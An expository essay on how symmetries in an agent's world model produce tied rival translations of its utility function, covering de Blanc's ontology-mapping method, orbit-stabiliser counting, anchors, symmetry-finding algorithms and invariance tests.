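# Symmetries of world models and the rival translations of values they allow

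## Why a symmetric world model has several equally good translations

An agent's world model represents its surroundings as a set of possible states, with rules for how actions change them and what the agent observes in each. Decision theory pairs this model with a utility function, which gives each state a number for how good it is. The agent chooses the action whose predicted results have the highest utility on average. The utility function is defined only on that model's states, so if the agent switches to a better model, the new states have no utilities. The agent then has to restate its old goal in terms of the new states before it can plan.

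A translation maps the states of the new model to those of the old one, so that the old utilities carry over to the new model. A model may have a symmetry, such as a mirror reflection or a swap of two indistinguishable objects, that rearranges its states without changing its predictions. Several translations then fit the two models' predictions equally well. These rival translations can assign different utilities to the same state. They arise in questions about left and right, identical particles and exact duplicates of a person. Physicists have long dealt with a closely related problem under the name of gauge freedom, the freedom to change a theory's variables without changing anything measurable.

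The problem arises only for agents that have world models and change them. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) argued that complex artificial agents would have to learn their models rather than be given them, and proposed utility functions defined on the learned model. There is also some theoretical reason to expect capable agents to have world models. *General agents contain world models* (2025) sets out to recover an environment's dynamics from an agent's behaviour. It cites a related result by Richens and Everitt (2024) that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changed conditions must have learned a causal model of its world.

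### De Blanc's method

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) gives a concrete procedure for translating a goal from one world model, which he calls an "ontology", to another. An ontological crisis occurs when an agent's goal no longer has a clear meaning in its new ontology. In his example, an agent that models the world with classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by how atoms move. If the agent switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, and may not appear at all, it is no longer obvious which states satisfy the goal.

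An agent could avoid the crisis by caring only about its own sensory inputs, since the set of possible inputs stays the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because the people who build an agent care about what it does to the environment, and an input signal is a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

His method applies to finite state models. Such a model has *n* hidden states. At each time step the agent performs an action *x*, the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on *x* and on the previous state, and the agent receives an observation with probabilities that depend only on the new state. Two kinds of matrix hold all of this:

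- For each action *x* there is an *n* × *n* matrix Tˣ. Its *j*-th column lists the probability of each possible next state if the agent performs *x* in state *j*.
- A single matrix A covers the observations. Its *j*-th column lists the probability of each possible observation in state *j*.

Subscripts tell the models apart, with 0 for the old model and 1 for the new.

The translation is a map φ from new states to old ones. It may be uncertain, so that a new state corresponds to old state 2 or old state 3, each with probability one half. As a matrix, φ has a row for each old state and a column for each new state. If U is the utility function on the old model, the translated utility function is U∘φ ("U after φ"). It gives each new state the average utility of the old states to which φ sends it, weighted by probability.

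De Blanc asks three things of φ. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that some one-to-one matching of their states preserves all their structure, φ should be such a matching. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be such a matching.

A good reason not to let labels matter is that data do not supply them. A hidden Markov model is a finite state model without actions. *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (2013) proves that the distribution of three successive observations is in general enough to recover such a model's transition and observation probabilities, up to a relabeling of the hidden states. Two agents could therefore learn the same model from the same data and still number its states differently.

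To find φ, de Blanc introduces a second map from old states to new ones. He writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not undo φ exactly; call it ψ. The two maps together should let each model simulate the other. Take a new state, translate it with φ, let the old model predict the result of action *x*, and translate the prediction back with ψ. The outcome, ψT₀ˣφ, should be close to what the new model itself predicts, T₁ˣ. Observations should match too, so A₀φ should be close to A₁. The same conditions apply in the other direction, and the best pair of maps is the one that minimises

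Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. For a true distribution *p* and an approximation *q* it is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over all outcomes. It is zero when the two agree and infinite when *q* rules out something that can happen. For matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. (His printed formula has an extra factor in each observation term, which gives matrices of the wrong shape; the version above follows his description in words.)

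De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. The agent can step left or right, stays put if it walks into an end wall, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a hill-climbing program, which improves a guess by small steps, ten times from random starting points. The best result mapped each new end cell to the old cell at the same end, the second new cell to the second old one, and the fourth new cell to the third old one. It split the middle cell between the second and third old cells, with probabilities 0.503 and 0.496. The translated goal gave utility 1 to the right end of the longer corridor and 0 to every other cell, which is what most people would have wanted.

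De Blanc also observes that φ and ψ come close to undoing each other. This is a good description of mapping from four cells to five and back, where the two inner cells return to themselves with probabilities of about 0.85 and the end cells almost always do. It is less accurate for mapping from five cells to four and back, where the middle cell returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276. The translation still preserves the goal because the goal concerns an end cell, and the agent's sensors identify the ends. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is not computationally tractable for large models.

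### Symmetries and ties

The corridor hides a difficulty, because it has no symmetries of the relevant kind. To see this we need exact definitions.

An isomorphism from the new model to the old one is a one-to-one map φ with T₀ˣφ = φT₁ˣ for every action *x*, and A₀φ = A₁. The first equation means that acting and then translating gives the same result as translating and then acting. The second means that matched states look the same to the agent. An automorphism is an isomorphism of a model with itself, which is a reshuffling σ of the states with σTˣ = Tˣσ and Aσ = A. In the corridor, σ must leave each end cell in place, because the ends look different from every other cell and from each other. Each remaining cell is the only one at its distance from a given end, so it must also stay in place, and the only automorphism is the identity, which moves nothing.

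The automorphisms of a model form a group, meaning that the identity is one of them, performing two in a row gives another, and each has an inverse among them. The orbit of a state is the set of states to which the automorphisms can move it, and its stabiliser is the set of automorphisms that leave it where it is. Utility functions also have orbits and stabilisers. An automorphism σ turns a utility function U into U∘σ, so the orbit of U is the set of all functions U∘σ, and its stabiliser, written Stab(U), is the set of automorphisms for which U∘σ = U.

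Suppose σ is an automorphism of the old model, and φ and ψ are any pair of maps. We can replace φ with σφ (translate, then reshuffle) and ψ with ψσ⁻¹ (undo the reshuffle, then translate back). Checking the four terms shows that the new pair scores exactly as well as the original pair.

- In the first, ψσ⁻¹T₀ˣσφ takes the place of ψT₀ˣφ. Since σ commutes with T₀ˣ, the σ and σ⁻¹ cancel and nothing has changed.
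- In the second, A₀σφ equals A₀φ, because A₀σ = A₀.
- In the third, σφT₁ˣψσ⁻¹ takes the place of φT₁ˣψ. This is the same table of numbers with its rows and columns in a new order. T₀ˣ looks the same after that reordering, so each number in one table still faces the same number in the other, and the divergences add up to the same total.
- In the fourth, the columns of A₁ψ change their order. The columns of A₀ look the same after that change, so again the total stands.

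The argument applies to any translation φ, good or bad. Its reshuffled version has the same score, so further optimisation cannot separate the two. A symmetry τ of the new model has the same effect, since φτ has the same score as φ.

If the two models are isomorphic, we can count the rivals. Pick one isomorphism φ. Any other isomorphism φ′ has the form σφ for some automorphism σ of the old model, namely σ = φ′φ⁻¹, so there are exactly as many isomorphisms as automorphisms. They do not all give different goals. Two automorphisms σ and ρ give the same translated utility when U∘σ = U∘ρ, which is to say when σρ⁻¹ belongs to Stab(U). The automorphisms therefore fall into batches of size |Stab(U)|, with one translated utility for each batch, and the number of distinct translated utilities is

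|Aut| / |Stab(U)|,

where |Aut| is the number of automorphisms. Mathematicians will recognise the orbit–stabiliser theorem. A goal has one translation if every symmetry of the model leaves it alone, and the more symmetries disturb it, the more rivals it has.

### Four rooms in a ring

Suppose an agent's world model has four identical-looking rooms arranged in a ring and numbered 0 to 3. The agent has two actions, "clockwise" and "anticlockwise", which move it one room in that direction. It then adopts a new model that also has four identical-looking rooms in a ring, but they are named *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*.

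An automorphism of the ring has to respect the clockwise step. If it sends room 0 to room 2, it must send room 1 to room 3, so the destination of room 0 determines where every other room goes. The four automorphisms are therefore the rotations by zero, one, two and three rooms. A reflection is not an automorphism, because it would turn the clockwise action into an anticlockwise one. The counting formula then gives the following.

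| Goal in the old ring | Rotations that leave it unchanged | Distinct translated goals |
|---|---|---|
| Be in room 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Be in room 0 or room 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All rooms equally good | 4 | 1 |

An agent that wanted to be in room 0 could now want to be in *a*, *b*, *c* or *d*, and nothing in either model favours one over the others. If it wanted to be in room 0 or room 2, there are two equally good translations, "*a* or *c*" and "*b* or *d*". If it had no preference between the rooms, the only translation is to have no preference between *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*.

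De Blanc's criterion gives all four rotations a perfect score of 0, so it cannot choose among them. It also rules out the obvious compromise, the uniform map, which treats the rotations alike by sending every new room to each old room with probability one quarter. In the true models, each action leads to one room with certainty, but the uniform map spreads the prediction evenly over four rooms, which adds ln 4 to the score for each column. There are four columns for each of two actions in each of two directions, so the transition terms add up to 16 ln 4, or about 22.2 nats (the unit of information when logarithms are natural).

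The ring also shows a flaw in the criterion unrelated to labels. Four maps that reverse the ring also score 0, even though they are not isomorphisms. For example, let φ send the new room in position *i* to old room −*i*, counting round the ring, and let ψ send old room *i* to new position 2 − *i*. Applying φ and then ψ moves every room half a turn. Reversing the direction of a step also shifts its endpoint by half a turn on a ring of four, so the two errors cancel and each step, clockwise or anticlockwise, translates there and back correctly. A third action, "stay put", would rule these maps out by forcing ψ to undo φ. The maps add no new rivals to the goals in the table, but they would for other goals.

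On this ring, de Blanc's first two requirements contradict each other. Suppose a procedure takes the matrices of the two models and returns a single map φ, without regard to labels. Renumbering the old rooms by a rotation σ leaves the matrices unchanged, so the procedure returns the same φ. But if labels make no difference, the map should rotate with the rooms, from φ to σφ. Both can be true only if σφ = φ for every rotation σ, which means that each column of φ gives all four old rooms the same probability. The only map that satisfies the requirement about labels is therefore the uniform one, which is not an isomorphism. It turns the goal "be in room 0" into a utility of one quarter everywhere, the same result as averaging the goal over all its rotations, so the agent has no reason to go anywhere.

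The two requirements conflict only if the model has a symmetry. In a model without one, such as the corridor, the labels are just as arbitrary, but the structure alone identifies each state, so both requirements can be met.

The same problem arises in neural networks whose output must rotate whenever their input does. *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (2024) proposes that the function return a set of answers, and that the set as a whole respect the symmetry. Here the function would return all four rotations, which is accurate but does not tell the agent where to go. The paper also discusses adding random noise to break the tie, and proves that in some cases no method does better. De Blanc's program already has such noise, because it starts from random values. On the ring, different runs would presumably settle on different rotations, so where the agent ended up would depend on a random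 number that nobody had considered part of its goal.

Whether the compromise map scores well depends on the criterion. In graph matching, the task of pairing up the points of two networks so that their connections agree, a common technique relaxes the problem to allow fractional pairings. *Exact Recovery with Symmetries for the Doubly-Stochastic Relaxation* (2017) studies this technique when the networks are symmetric, as they often are in matching the shapes of objects. Several exact matchings then exist, and every weighted average of them also solves the relaxed problem. The uniform map on the ring is the average of the four rotations, and it satisfies T₀ˣφ = φT₁ˣ, the equation from the definition of an isomorphism. A criterion based on that equation alone would therefore detect no error, even though the map would make the agent indifferent. The map fails de Blanc's test because the test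 involves translating there and back, and averaging several maps loses information that translating back cannot recover.

Two states that an automorphism exchanges give the same predictions for every possible sequence of actions, so an agent that kept only what it needed for prediction would merge the four rooms into one. That is one possible treatment of the problem, but it would leave "be in room 0" with no counterpart. De Blanc has in mind a programmer who writes the first model by hand and attaches utilities to its states. Such a programmer can easily include distinctions that the agent's sensors cannot detect, such as those between the four rooms.

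### Anchors

Suppose room 0 has a light, and the agent has a sensor that fires only in the lit room. If both models include the light, an isomorphism has to match the lit room of one to the lit room of the other. The three rotations that move room 0 are then no longer automorphisms. Only the identity remains, so the goal has one translation. So does any other goal about the rooms, including "be in room 2", because room 2 is now the room opposite the light. An anchor is an observation, object or act of pointing that breaks a symmetry and so selects one translation.

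An anchor can rule out some symmetries and leave others. With lights in rooms 0 and 2, the half-turn is still a symmetry, and it swaps those two rooms. "Be in room 0" therefore has two translations, while "be in room 0 or room 2" has one.

The old model must contain the anchor too. Suppose the agent discovers the light only when it adopts the new model, and the old model gave the sensor the same small chance of firing in every room. The old ring still has all four rotations, so the four-way tie remains. The agent can now tell the new rooms apart, but the old model does not specify where room 0 is relative to the light. Better sensors alone do not repair a goal defined without reference to anything they detect. Other knowledge might break the tie, such as certainty at the moment of the change that the agent is in room 0. But de Blanc's criterion compares only the rules of the two models and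 does not use the agent's beliefs about where it is.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) reach a related conclusion with a different argument. Two agents, Alice and Bob, have models that predict the same observations but explain them by different hidden variables. Each agent's hidden variable accounts for everything that two observations have in common, so the observations are independent once its value is known. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure Bob's variable determines hers, whatever variable he uses, exactly when she can work hers out from either observation alone. The condition is necessary because Bob might use one of the observations itself as his hidden variable. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, which can be worked out from any sizeable chunk of the gas.

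A goal about such a variable has no rivals that come from a symmetry, because a symmetry that leaves every observation unchanged also leaves unchanged anything the observations determine. In the unlit ring, by contrast, the views reveal nothing about the room number. The theorem still holds if its conditions are met with small errors, but it does not help with every goal, because for many sets of observations no such variable exists.

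### Why fixed sensors and actions make the problem easier

De Blanc treats the agent's possible actions and observations as fixed features of its body, the same in both models. Wentworth and Lorell similarly assume that Alice and Bob agree on what the observations are. *Agents over Cartesian World Models* calls this kind of line between an agent and its environment a "Cartesian boundary". The assumption is reasonable for many artificial agents. For example, *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments. The agent has to work out what objects there are, how they behave and what the goal is, but it receives a list of its available actions at the start, without a description of their effects.

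If the list of actions and observations is fixed, a symmetry must map every action and every observation to itself. Each of these conditions rules out reshufflings that would otherwise count as symmetries. If the agent's body changes along with its model, the conditions no longer apply, and a symmetry may rename the actions and observations as well as the states, provided it does so consistently.

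The ring now has eight symmetries, because a reflection is allowed if it also swaps "clockwise" and "anticlockwise". "Be in room 0" still has four translations, because two of the eight symmetries (the identity and one reflection) leave room 0 in place, and the formula gives eight divided by two. Another agent might value room 0 most, room 1 second most and the other two not at all. Its values had four translations when the actions were fixed and have eight now that they are free, because the second-best room can be on either side of the best one.

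With fixed sensors and actions, the corridor had no symmetry except the identity, and de Blanc's program found the obvious answer. Suppose the agent receives new motors and sensors, with no record of which motor used to be "left" or which signal used to mean "right end". The model then has a symmetry that turns the corridor end for end and swaps the two actions and the two end signals to match. (A reflection of real space is a harder case, because it depends on physics too.) The goal "stand at the right end" now has a rival, "stand at the left end", with exactly the same score. De Blanc lists the replacement of an agent's sensors or motors among the problems his method leaves open.

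## Finding the symmetries of a world model

An agent needs a list of its model's symmetries before it can count the rival translations of a goal. The length of the list depends on what a symmetry must preserve. Every symmetry must preserve the model's laws, which are the probabilities with which actions change states and states produce observations. A definition may also require a symmetry to preserve the names of the actions, the names of the sensor signals or the starting state.

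### What to hold fixed

The unlit ring of four rooms has four symmetries, all rotations, if action names must stay fixed. Letting a symmetry swap "clockwise" and "anticlockwise" adds four reflections.

Sensor names work the same way. Suppose room 0 has a red light, room 2 has a blue light, and the other two rooms are dark.

| What a symmetry may rename | Symmetries of the ring with two lights |
|---|---|
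| Nothing | 1: the identity |
| Actions | 2: the identity and the reflection that exchanges the dark rooms |
| Sensor signals | 2: the identity and the half-turn, which exchanges red and blue |
| Both | 4: all of these, and the reflection that exchanges the lit rooms |

The row that applies depends on whether the agent still knows which of its motors and sensor signals is which. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) allows states, actions and observations to be relabelled together, which suits the agents it studies because they must cooperate without having agreed on conventions.

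*High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) also requires a symmetry to preserve the probability of each starting state. If the agent is certain to start in room 0 of the unlit ring, only two of the eight symmetries meet this condition. When translating a goal, the condition is legitimate only if the agent knows where it starts in both models, because otherwise the starting state can't serve as an anchor.

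### Symmetries of the laws and of a single state

A law can have symmetries that a particular state lacks. Gravity works the same way in every direction, but each planet's orbit lies in a particular plane. A translation has to cover every state the agent might reach, so the symmetries of the laws determine how many rival translations there are.

Comparing single states would also miss some symmetries of the laws. *Symmetries as Isomorphisms* (Chen 2024) gives the example of a boost, which adds the same velocity to every particle. Newton's laws still hold afterwards, but in general no rearrangement of space that preserves distances turns the old velocities into the new ones.

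A rule that singles out one state can break a symmetry. In *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes*, Narayanamurthy and Ravindran (2008) studied a football game on a grid that seemed symmetric about its centre line. Their program found that it was not, because the game always returned to the same starting position when the attacker ran into the defender. They changed the rule so that the game returned to that position or its mirror image with equal probability, and the program then found the symmetry.

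### Decision processes and the reward

A Markov decision process is a world model in which the agent can see the state and receives a numerical reward for each action. Write P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) for the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, and R(*s*, *a*) for the reward. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran define a symmetry as a one-to-one map *f* of the states onto themselves, together with a one-to-one map *g*ₛ for each state *s*, which takes the actions available in *s* to those available in *f*(*s*). The maps must satisfy two equations for all states and actions:

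P(*f*(*s*′) | *f*(*s*), *g*ₛ(*a*)) = P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)

R(*f*(*s*), *g*ₛ(*a*)) = R(*s*, *a*)

The action map may differ from state to state, so a symmetry can do more than rename each motor once for all states. In the football game, for example, "north" and "hold" have the same effect beside the northern wall, so a symmetry can swap them there and leave them unchanged elsewhere. This swap maps every state to itself, so it creates no rival translations of a goal about states.

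To translate its goal, an agent must drop the second equation. *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano, 2026) works through a ring of three states in which the reward encourages the agent to keep returning to state 2. The paper uses a symmetry that exchanges states 1 and 3 and swaps left with right. Only this symmetry and the identity preserve the reward. The transitions alone have six symmetries, three rotations and three reflections, so by the counting formula the goal has 6/2 = 3 translations, one for each state to which the agent might keep returning. If we also required symmetries to preserve the reward, we would find only the two that leave the goal unchanged, and the formula would give 2/2 = 1. It would give 1 for every goal, because the search would have discarded every symmetry that produces a rival translation.

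Most published methods include the reward because they are designed to save computation or coordinate agents. With the definition above, setting the reward to zero everywhere before searching removes its influence. This does not work for *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), which counts a relabelling as a symmetry if it preserves a policy's expected total reward. Every relabelling would meet that condition if the reward were zero.

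### Searching a finite model

If actions and sensors keep their names, the search for symmetries can begin with colour refinement. This procedure first colours each state according to the observations it produces. If two states of the same colour differ in their probability of moving to some colour under some action, it gives them different colours, and it repeats this step until nothing changes. A symmetry can only exchange states of the same colour. De Blanc's five-cell corridor starts with three colours, one for each end and one for the cells between. The second cell then gets its own colour because a step left leads to the left end, and the fourth because a step right leads to the right end. Every cell now has a different colour, so the identity is the only symmetry.

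States that share a colour after refinement may not be symmetric. Suppose a model has two separate rings, one with three rooms and one with four, and all seven rooms look alike. Refinement leaves them all the same colour, since every step leads to another room of that colour. But no symmetry maps a room in one ring to a room in the other, because three clockwise steps bring the agent back to where it started only in the smaller ring.

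Refinement has instead produced a homomorphism, a map that may send several states to one state of a smaller model while preserving the laws. The probability of moving to a merged state is the sum of the probabilities of moving to the states that went into it. Here the smaller model has a single room. Every symmetry leaves the goal "be in the smaller ring" unchanged, so the counting formula gives it one translation, but the agent could not tell from any observation whether it had succeeded. A search for symmetries therefore misses some goals that depend on distinctions the agent cannot detect.

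To find the symmetries themselves, a program picks a state that shares its colour with others, gives it a colour of its own and refines again. On the unlit ring, singling out room 0 soon gives every room a different colour. The program then goes back and singles out room 1 instead. Matching each room in the first result to the room with the same colour in the second gives the rotation by one room, and repeating that rotation gives the other rotations.

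When symmetries may rename actions, Narayanamurthy and Ravindran first replace the named actions between each pair of states with sorted lists of their probabilities and rewards, to remove the names. They then give the resulting graph to NAutY, a program that finds graph symmetries, and work out which renamings of actions fit each symmetry. They prove that finding the symmetries of a decision process is as hard as deciding whether two graphs are isomorphic, up to a polynomial factor in running time. No known algorithm always solves that problem in polynomial time. NAutY is fast on typical random graphs but can take exponential time in the worst case.

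Size is often the more immediate obstacle. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran reached NAutY's size limit with the football game on an 11 × 10 grid, which has 11,990 states. Larger models are usually described compactly, without listing their states, but this does not make the problem easy. Shleyfman (2019) shows in *On Computational Complexity of Automorphism Groups in Classical Planning* that finding the symmetries of a compactly described planning task is at least as hard as graph isomorphism.

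### Approximate symmetries

A model learned from data will rarely have exact symmetries, because its probabilities are estimates. Maps that preserve the probabilities to within some tolerance can be accepted as approximate symmetries, but they may not form a group. Suppose a move in the ring succeeds with probability 0.90 from room 0, 0.92 from room 1, 0.94 from room 2 and 0.92 from room 3, and a failed move leaves the agent where it is. Rotating by one room changes each probability by 0.02, and rotating by two changes some of them by 0.04. With a tolerance of 0.03, rotating by one room is accepted but doing it twice is not. When the accepted maps don't form a group, orbits are not well defined and the counting formula does not apply.

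De Blanc's criterion would also stop producing exact ties. It would select whichever translation fitted the estimates slightly better, so measurement noise could determine the agent's goal. An agent should treat two translations as tied if error in its estimates could explain the difference between their scores.

One way to keep an exact group is to specify it in advance and learn only how it acts. *MIRROR* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this for robot arms that see through a fixed camera. Rotating a drawer on a table changes both the image and the command needed to open the drawer, and the change in the image is hard to write down by hand. The method compresses the images and trains a network to convert images and commands into a form in which a rotation is a simple matrix. The training data are records of an observation, an action, the next observation and the reward. A second network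 learns to tell transformed records from real ones, and the first learns to make them indistinguishable. Training also penalizes the first network if the zero rotation changes anything, if a rotation and its inverse do not cancel, or if two rotations in a row differ from their combination.

The last penalty applies when two transformations in a row don't have the same effect as their combination, a failure the other penalties can miss. Liu and colleagues give the example of a rule under which a rotation by angle θ adds sin θ to a number. The zero rotation adds nothing and opposite rotations cancel, but two quarter-turns add 2, while a half-turn adds 0.

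They tested the method on four simulated tasks, with 100,000 training records for each. The average error in combining rotations was 0.717, compared with 1.838 for an adapted earlier method that penalised only errors in the zero rotation. When they removed the penalty for errors in combining rotations, the error rose to 1.134. They then trained robots to imitate recorded behaviour. Averaging each robot's decision over 16 learned rotations raised the success rate from 80.5% to 85.1%. The learned transformations are therefore useful, but they are not exact symmetries, because some error remains.

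Three features would need to change before an agent could use this method to find rival translations:

- The records include the reward, which has to go for the reason given above.
- The researchers specified a group of rotations. A group without reflections cannot reveal a rival that swaps left and right.
- The method compares how often records occur, which depends on the robot's habits as well as on the laws. If an agent on the ring had mostly moved clockwise, its records would fail the test for a reflection that is a perfectly good symmetry of the ring. Comparing the results of each action separately would avoid this, provided that the agent had tried every action often enough.

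Other methods do not need to be given the symmetry group in advance. *Explicit Discovery of Nonlinear Symmetries from Dynamic Data* (2025) presents a method that finds the number of independent continuous symmetries of a system and gives formulas for them, assuming that differential equations govern the system. But the method cannot find mirror reflections, because it builds symmetries from infinitesimal steps and no sequence of small rotations produces a reflection.

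### Belot's warning

Physicists often describe a theory by its solutions, the complete histories that its laws allow. They sometimes loosely define a symmetry as any map that turns solutions into solutions. The philosopher Belot (2013), in *Symmetry and Equivalence*, shows that this definition is far too broad. A map that swaps any two solutions and leaves the rest alone still turns solutions into solutions, so it counts as a symmetry. If solutions related by a symmetry always represent the same physical situation, then all of the theory's solutions represent the same one. Requiring the maps to be smooth barely reduces this problem.

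Finite world models avoid this particular problem because a symmetry must act on the states the same way at every moment. On the ring, no mapping of the rooms can exchange the history "circle clockwise from room 0" with "go back and forth between rooms 2 and 3", because the first visits four rooms and the second only two.

Belot also examines the narrower definitions of symmetry that mathematicians and physicists use. Each fails in some cases when used as a test of physical equivalence.

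| A symmetry must turn solutions into solutions and also… | Wrongly included | Wrongly excluded |
|---|---|---|
| come from a smooth change of the theory's variables | a weight on a spring at rest and the same weight swinging; any two solutions of the heat equation | no example given |
| preserve the Lagrangian, a function from which the equations of motion follow | the weight at rest and the weight swinging | boosts; changes of scale in general relativity |
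| preserve the energy function and the geometry of the space of states | circular orbits and elongated orbits of the same length | boosts; changes of scale |

The equation used for world models, σTˣ = Tˣσ, has the same problem. It excludes boosts, because a boost moves each body by a distance that grows with time, and σ does not depend on time. We can fix this by adding a clock reading *t* to the state. A boost by velocity *c* then adds *ct* to every position and *c* to every velocity, which satisfies the equation. But this also gives the weight on a spring an unwanted symmetry. In units where the weight swings as cos *t*, adding cos *t* to its position and −sin *t* to its velocity satisfies the equation too, and turns a weight at rest into one that swings for ever. Both maps add a fixed motion to the system's existing motion, so we can't tell from their form that only the boost is harmless.

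Observations can distinguish a boost of everything from the added swing. If the agent's sensors measure only distances between bodies, the boost leaves the readings unchanged, while the swing changes the distance between the weight and the fixed end of its spring. Dasgupta (2016), in *Symmetry as an Epistemic Notion*, argues that the idea of a symmetry depends on what we can know or observe. Read and Møller-Nielsen, in *Redundant Epistemic Symmetries*, object that on any such account symmetries become redundant as a guide to what is real. This objection has less force when the task is to translate a goal, because a symmetry supplies a rival translation and merely knowing that two states look alike does not.

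A mechanical search is also limited by how the model is written. *Hidden Symmetries and Model Reduction in Markov Decision Processes* (Joosten, 2022) describes symmetries that become accessible only after one rewrites a decision process in an equivalent form. The same search could therefore produce different lists of symmetries for equivalent models. Even a complete list would not show which symmetries connect states that are really equivalent, and Belot doubts that any formal definition can do so.

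## Testing a utility function for invariance

A utility function is invariant if it gives two states the same value whenever a symmetry of the model maps one to the other. By the counting formula, an invariant utility function has only one translation between isomorphic models. An agent that knows its model's symmetries can therefore check whether its utility function has rival translations before it changes models.

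### The test

The agent does not have to try every symmetry. It needs only a set of generators, which are symmetries that produce all the others when combined. On the unlit ring of four rooms, the rotation by one room is enough, because repeating it gives the other rotations. Write σ*s* for the state to which σ moves *s*. For a finite model, the test has three steps:

1. For each generator σ and each state *s*, compare U(σ*s*) with U(*s*). If they are always equal, the goal is invariant.
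2. If they are not, link each state to the states to which the generators move it. States with a chain of links between them form an orbit. List the orbits on which U varies.
3. On each of these orbits, subtract the lowest utility from the highest. Report the largest difference as a fraction of the range of U over the whole model.

To see why generators suffice, suppose σ and τ both leave U unchanged. Then U(στ*s*) = U(τ*s*), because τ*s* is itself a state, and U(τ*s*) = U(*s*), so στ also leaves U unchanged. So does σ⁻¹, since putting σ⁻¹*s* in place of *s* in U(σ*s*) = U(*s*) gives U(*s*) = U(σ⁻¹*s*). Ten interchangeable objects have 3,628,800 permutations, but only two need checking because they generate all the rest. One swaps the first two objects, and the other moves each object one place along, with the last going to the front.

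Checking only the generators can understate how large a failure is. If the four rooms are worth 0, 1, 2 and 1, rotating by one room never changes the utility by more than 1, but rooms 0 and 2 differ by 2. The third step therefore looks at whole orbits. Checking only the generators also doesn't show how many rival translations there are. "Be in room 0" and "be in room 0 or room 2" both fail the test for rotation by one room, but the second has half as many translations as the first.

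The third step reports a fraction because the units of utility are arbitrary. In standard utility theory, multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, doesn't change any choice between gambles. A difference of 1 is large if utilities run from 0 to 1 and tiny if they run from 0 to 1,000.

In an infinite model, the first step should allow for a change of scale and accept a symmetry if U(σ*s*) = *a*U(*s*) + *b* for every state *s*, with some fixed positive *a* and some fixed *b*. Suppose an agent on an endless line wants to be as far to the right as possible, and its utility is its position. Shifting the line by one unit adds 1 to every utility, so a strict test of whether U(σ*s*) = U(*s*) would fail, although the agent's preferences have not changed. In a finite model, allowing for a change of scale makes no difference. A symmetry only rearranges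 the states, so the highest and lowest utilities stay the same, which forces *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 unless U is constant.

Constants need more care when the goal is a reward that the agent collects at every step. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring travellers' preferences from their behaviour, notes that adding a constant to the reward is harmless only if the number of steps is fixed or otherwise controlled. An agent that loses 1 point for each step it spends in a maze will leave as quickly as it can. If we add 2 to the reward for each step, the agent will gain 1 point per step and stay in the maze for ever.

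### Splitting a goal into two parts

Any utility function on a finite model splits into an invariant part and a remainder. The invariant part is the average over the symmetry group,

Ū(*s*) = (1/|Aut|) Σ_σ U(σ*s*).

Every state in the orbit of *s* appears equally often in the sum, so Ū(*s*) is the average utility of that orbit. The remainder, U − Ū, averages to zero on every orbit. This is the only way to write U as an invariant function plus one that averages to zero on every orbit, because averaging such a sum over each orbit leaves the invariant function unchanged and removes the other.

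On the unlit ring, "be in room 0" averages to 1/4 in every room, as it did under the uniform map. The remainder, 3/4 in room 0 and −1/4 in the others, contains the whole goal, so averaging removes the goal. No other way of making the goal invariant would preserve it, because the four rooms form a single orbit and so every invariant utility function on the ring is constant.

Averaging preserves more of a goal when the goal also depends on something the symmetries leave unchanged. Suppose the agent has a battery that it can charge in any room. It gets 2 points for a charged battery and 1 point for being in room 0. The model now has eight states in two orbits, one with the battery charged and one with it empty. The average utility is 2.25 in the charged orbit and 0.25 in the empty one, so an agent with the averaged goal would still keep its battery charged but would not care which room it was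 in.

We can measure how much of a goal would survive by the share of U's variance that comes from its invariant part. If we weight all states equally, the variance of U is the variance of the invariant part plus the variance of the remainder. Here those two variances are 1 and 0.1875, so the invariant part's share is about 84%. For "be in room 0" on the original ring, the share is zero.

### Colthurst's proposal

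In 2013 Thomas Colthurst proposed that an agent should favour invariant utility functions when it translates its goal. He was responding to de Blanc's method, and pointed out that the translated utility U∘φ can look odd when the new model is more detailed. Suppose an agent believes that the world is a line of ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and wants to get to the high end, so that U(*x*) = *x*. It then learns that there are a hundred positions, ten for each of the old ones. If φ sends each new position to the old one that contains it, the translated utility is a staircase. It is flat across ten positions and then jumps by 1. (A probabilistic φ can smooth the steps.)

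A steady slope would be more natural, and Colthurst suggested a general way to get one. The agent starts with a prior, which scores every possible utility function on the new model by how reasonable it is in itself. It then chooses the function with the highest score, subject to the constraint that the new states φ sends to each old state *x* have average utility U(*x*). In the example, the staircase and the slope (*y* − 4.5)/10, where *y* is the new position, both satisfy the constraint. With a prior that favours smooth functions, the agent would choose the slope.

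Colthurst called the considerations behind the prior "meta-preferences", or preferences about what to prefer, and gave smoothness, symmetry and simplicity as examples. For symmetry, he proposed that if a group acts on the states in a way compatible with the agent's actions, the prior should strongly favour utility functions invariant under the group. He stressed that mathematics would not supply all of the meta-preferences and that the designer would have to choose good ones.

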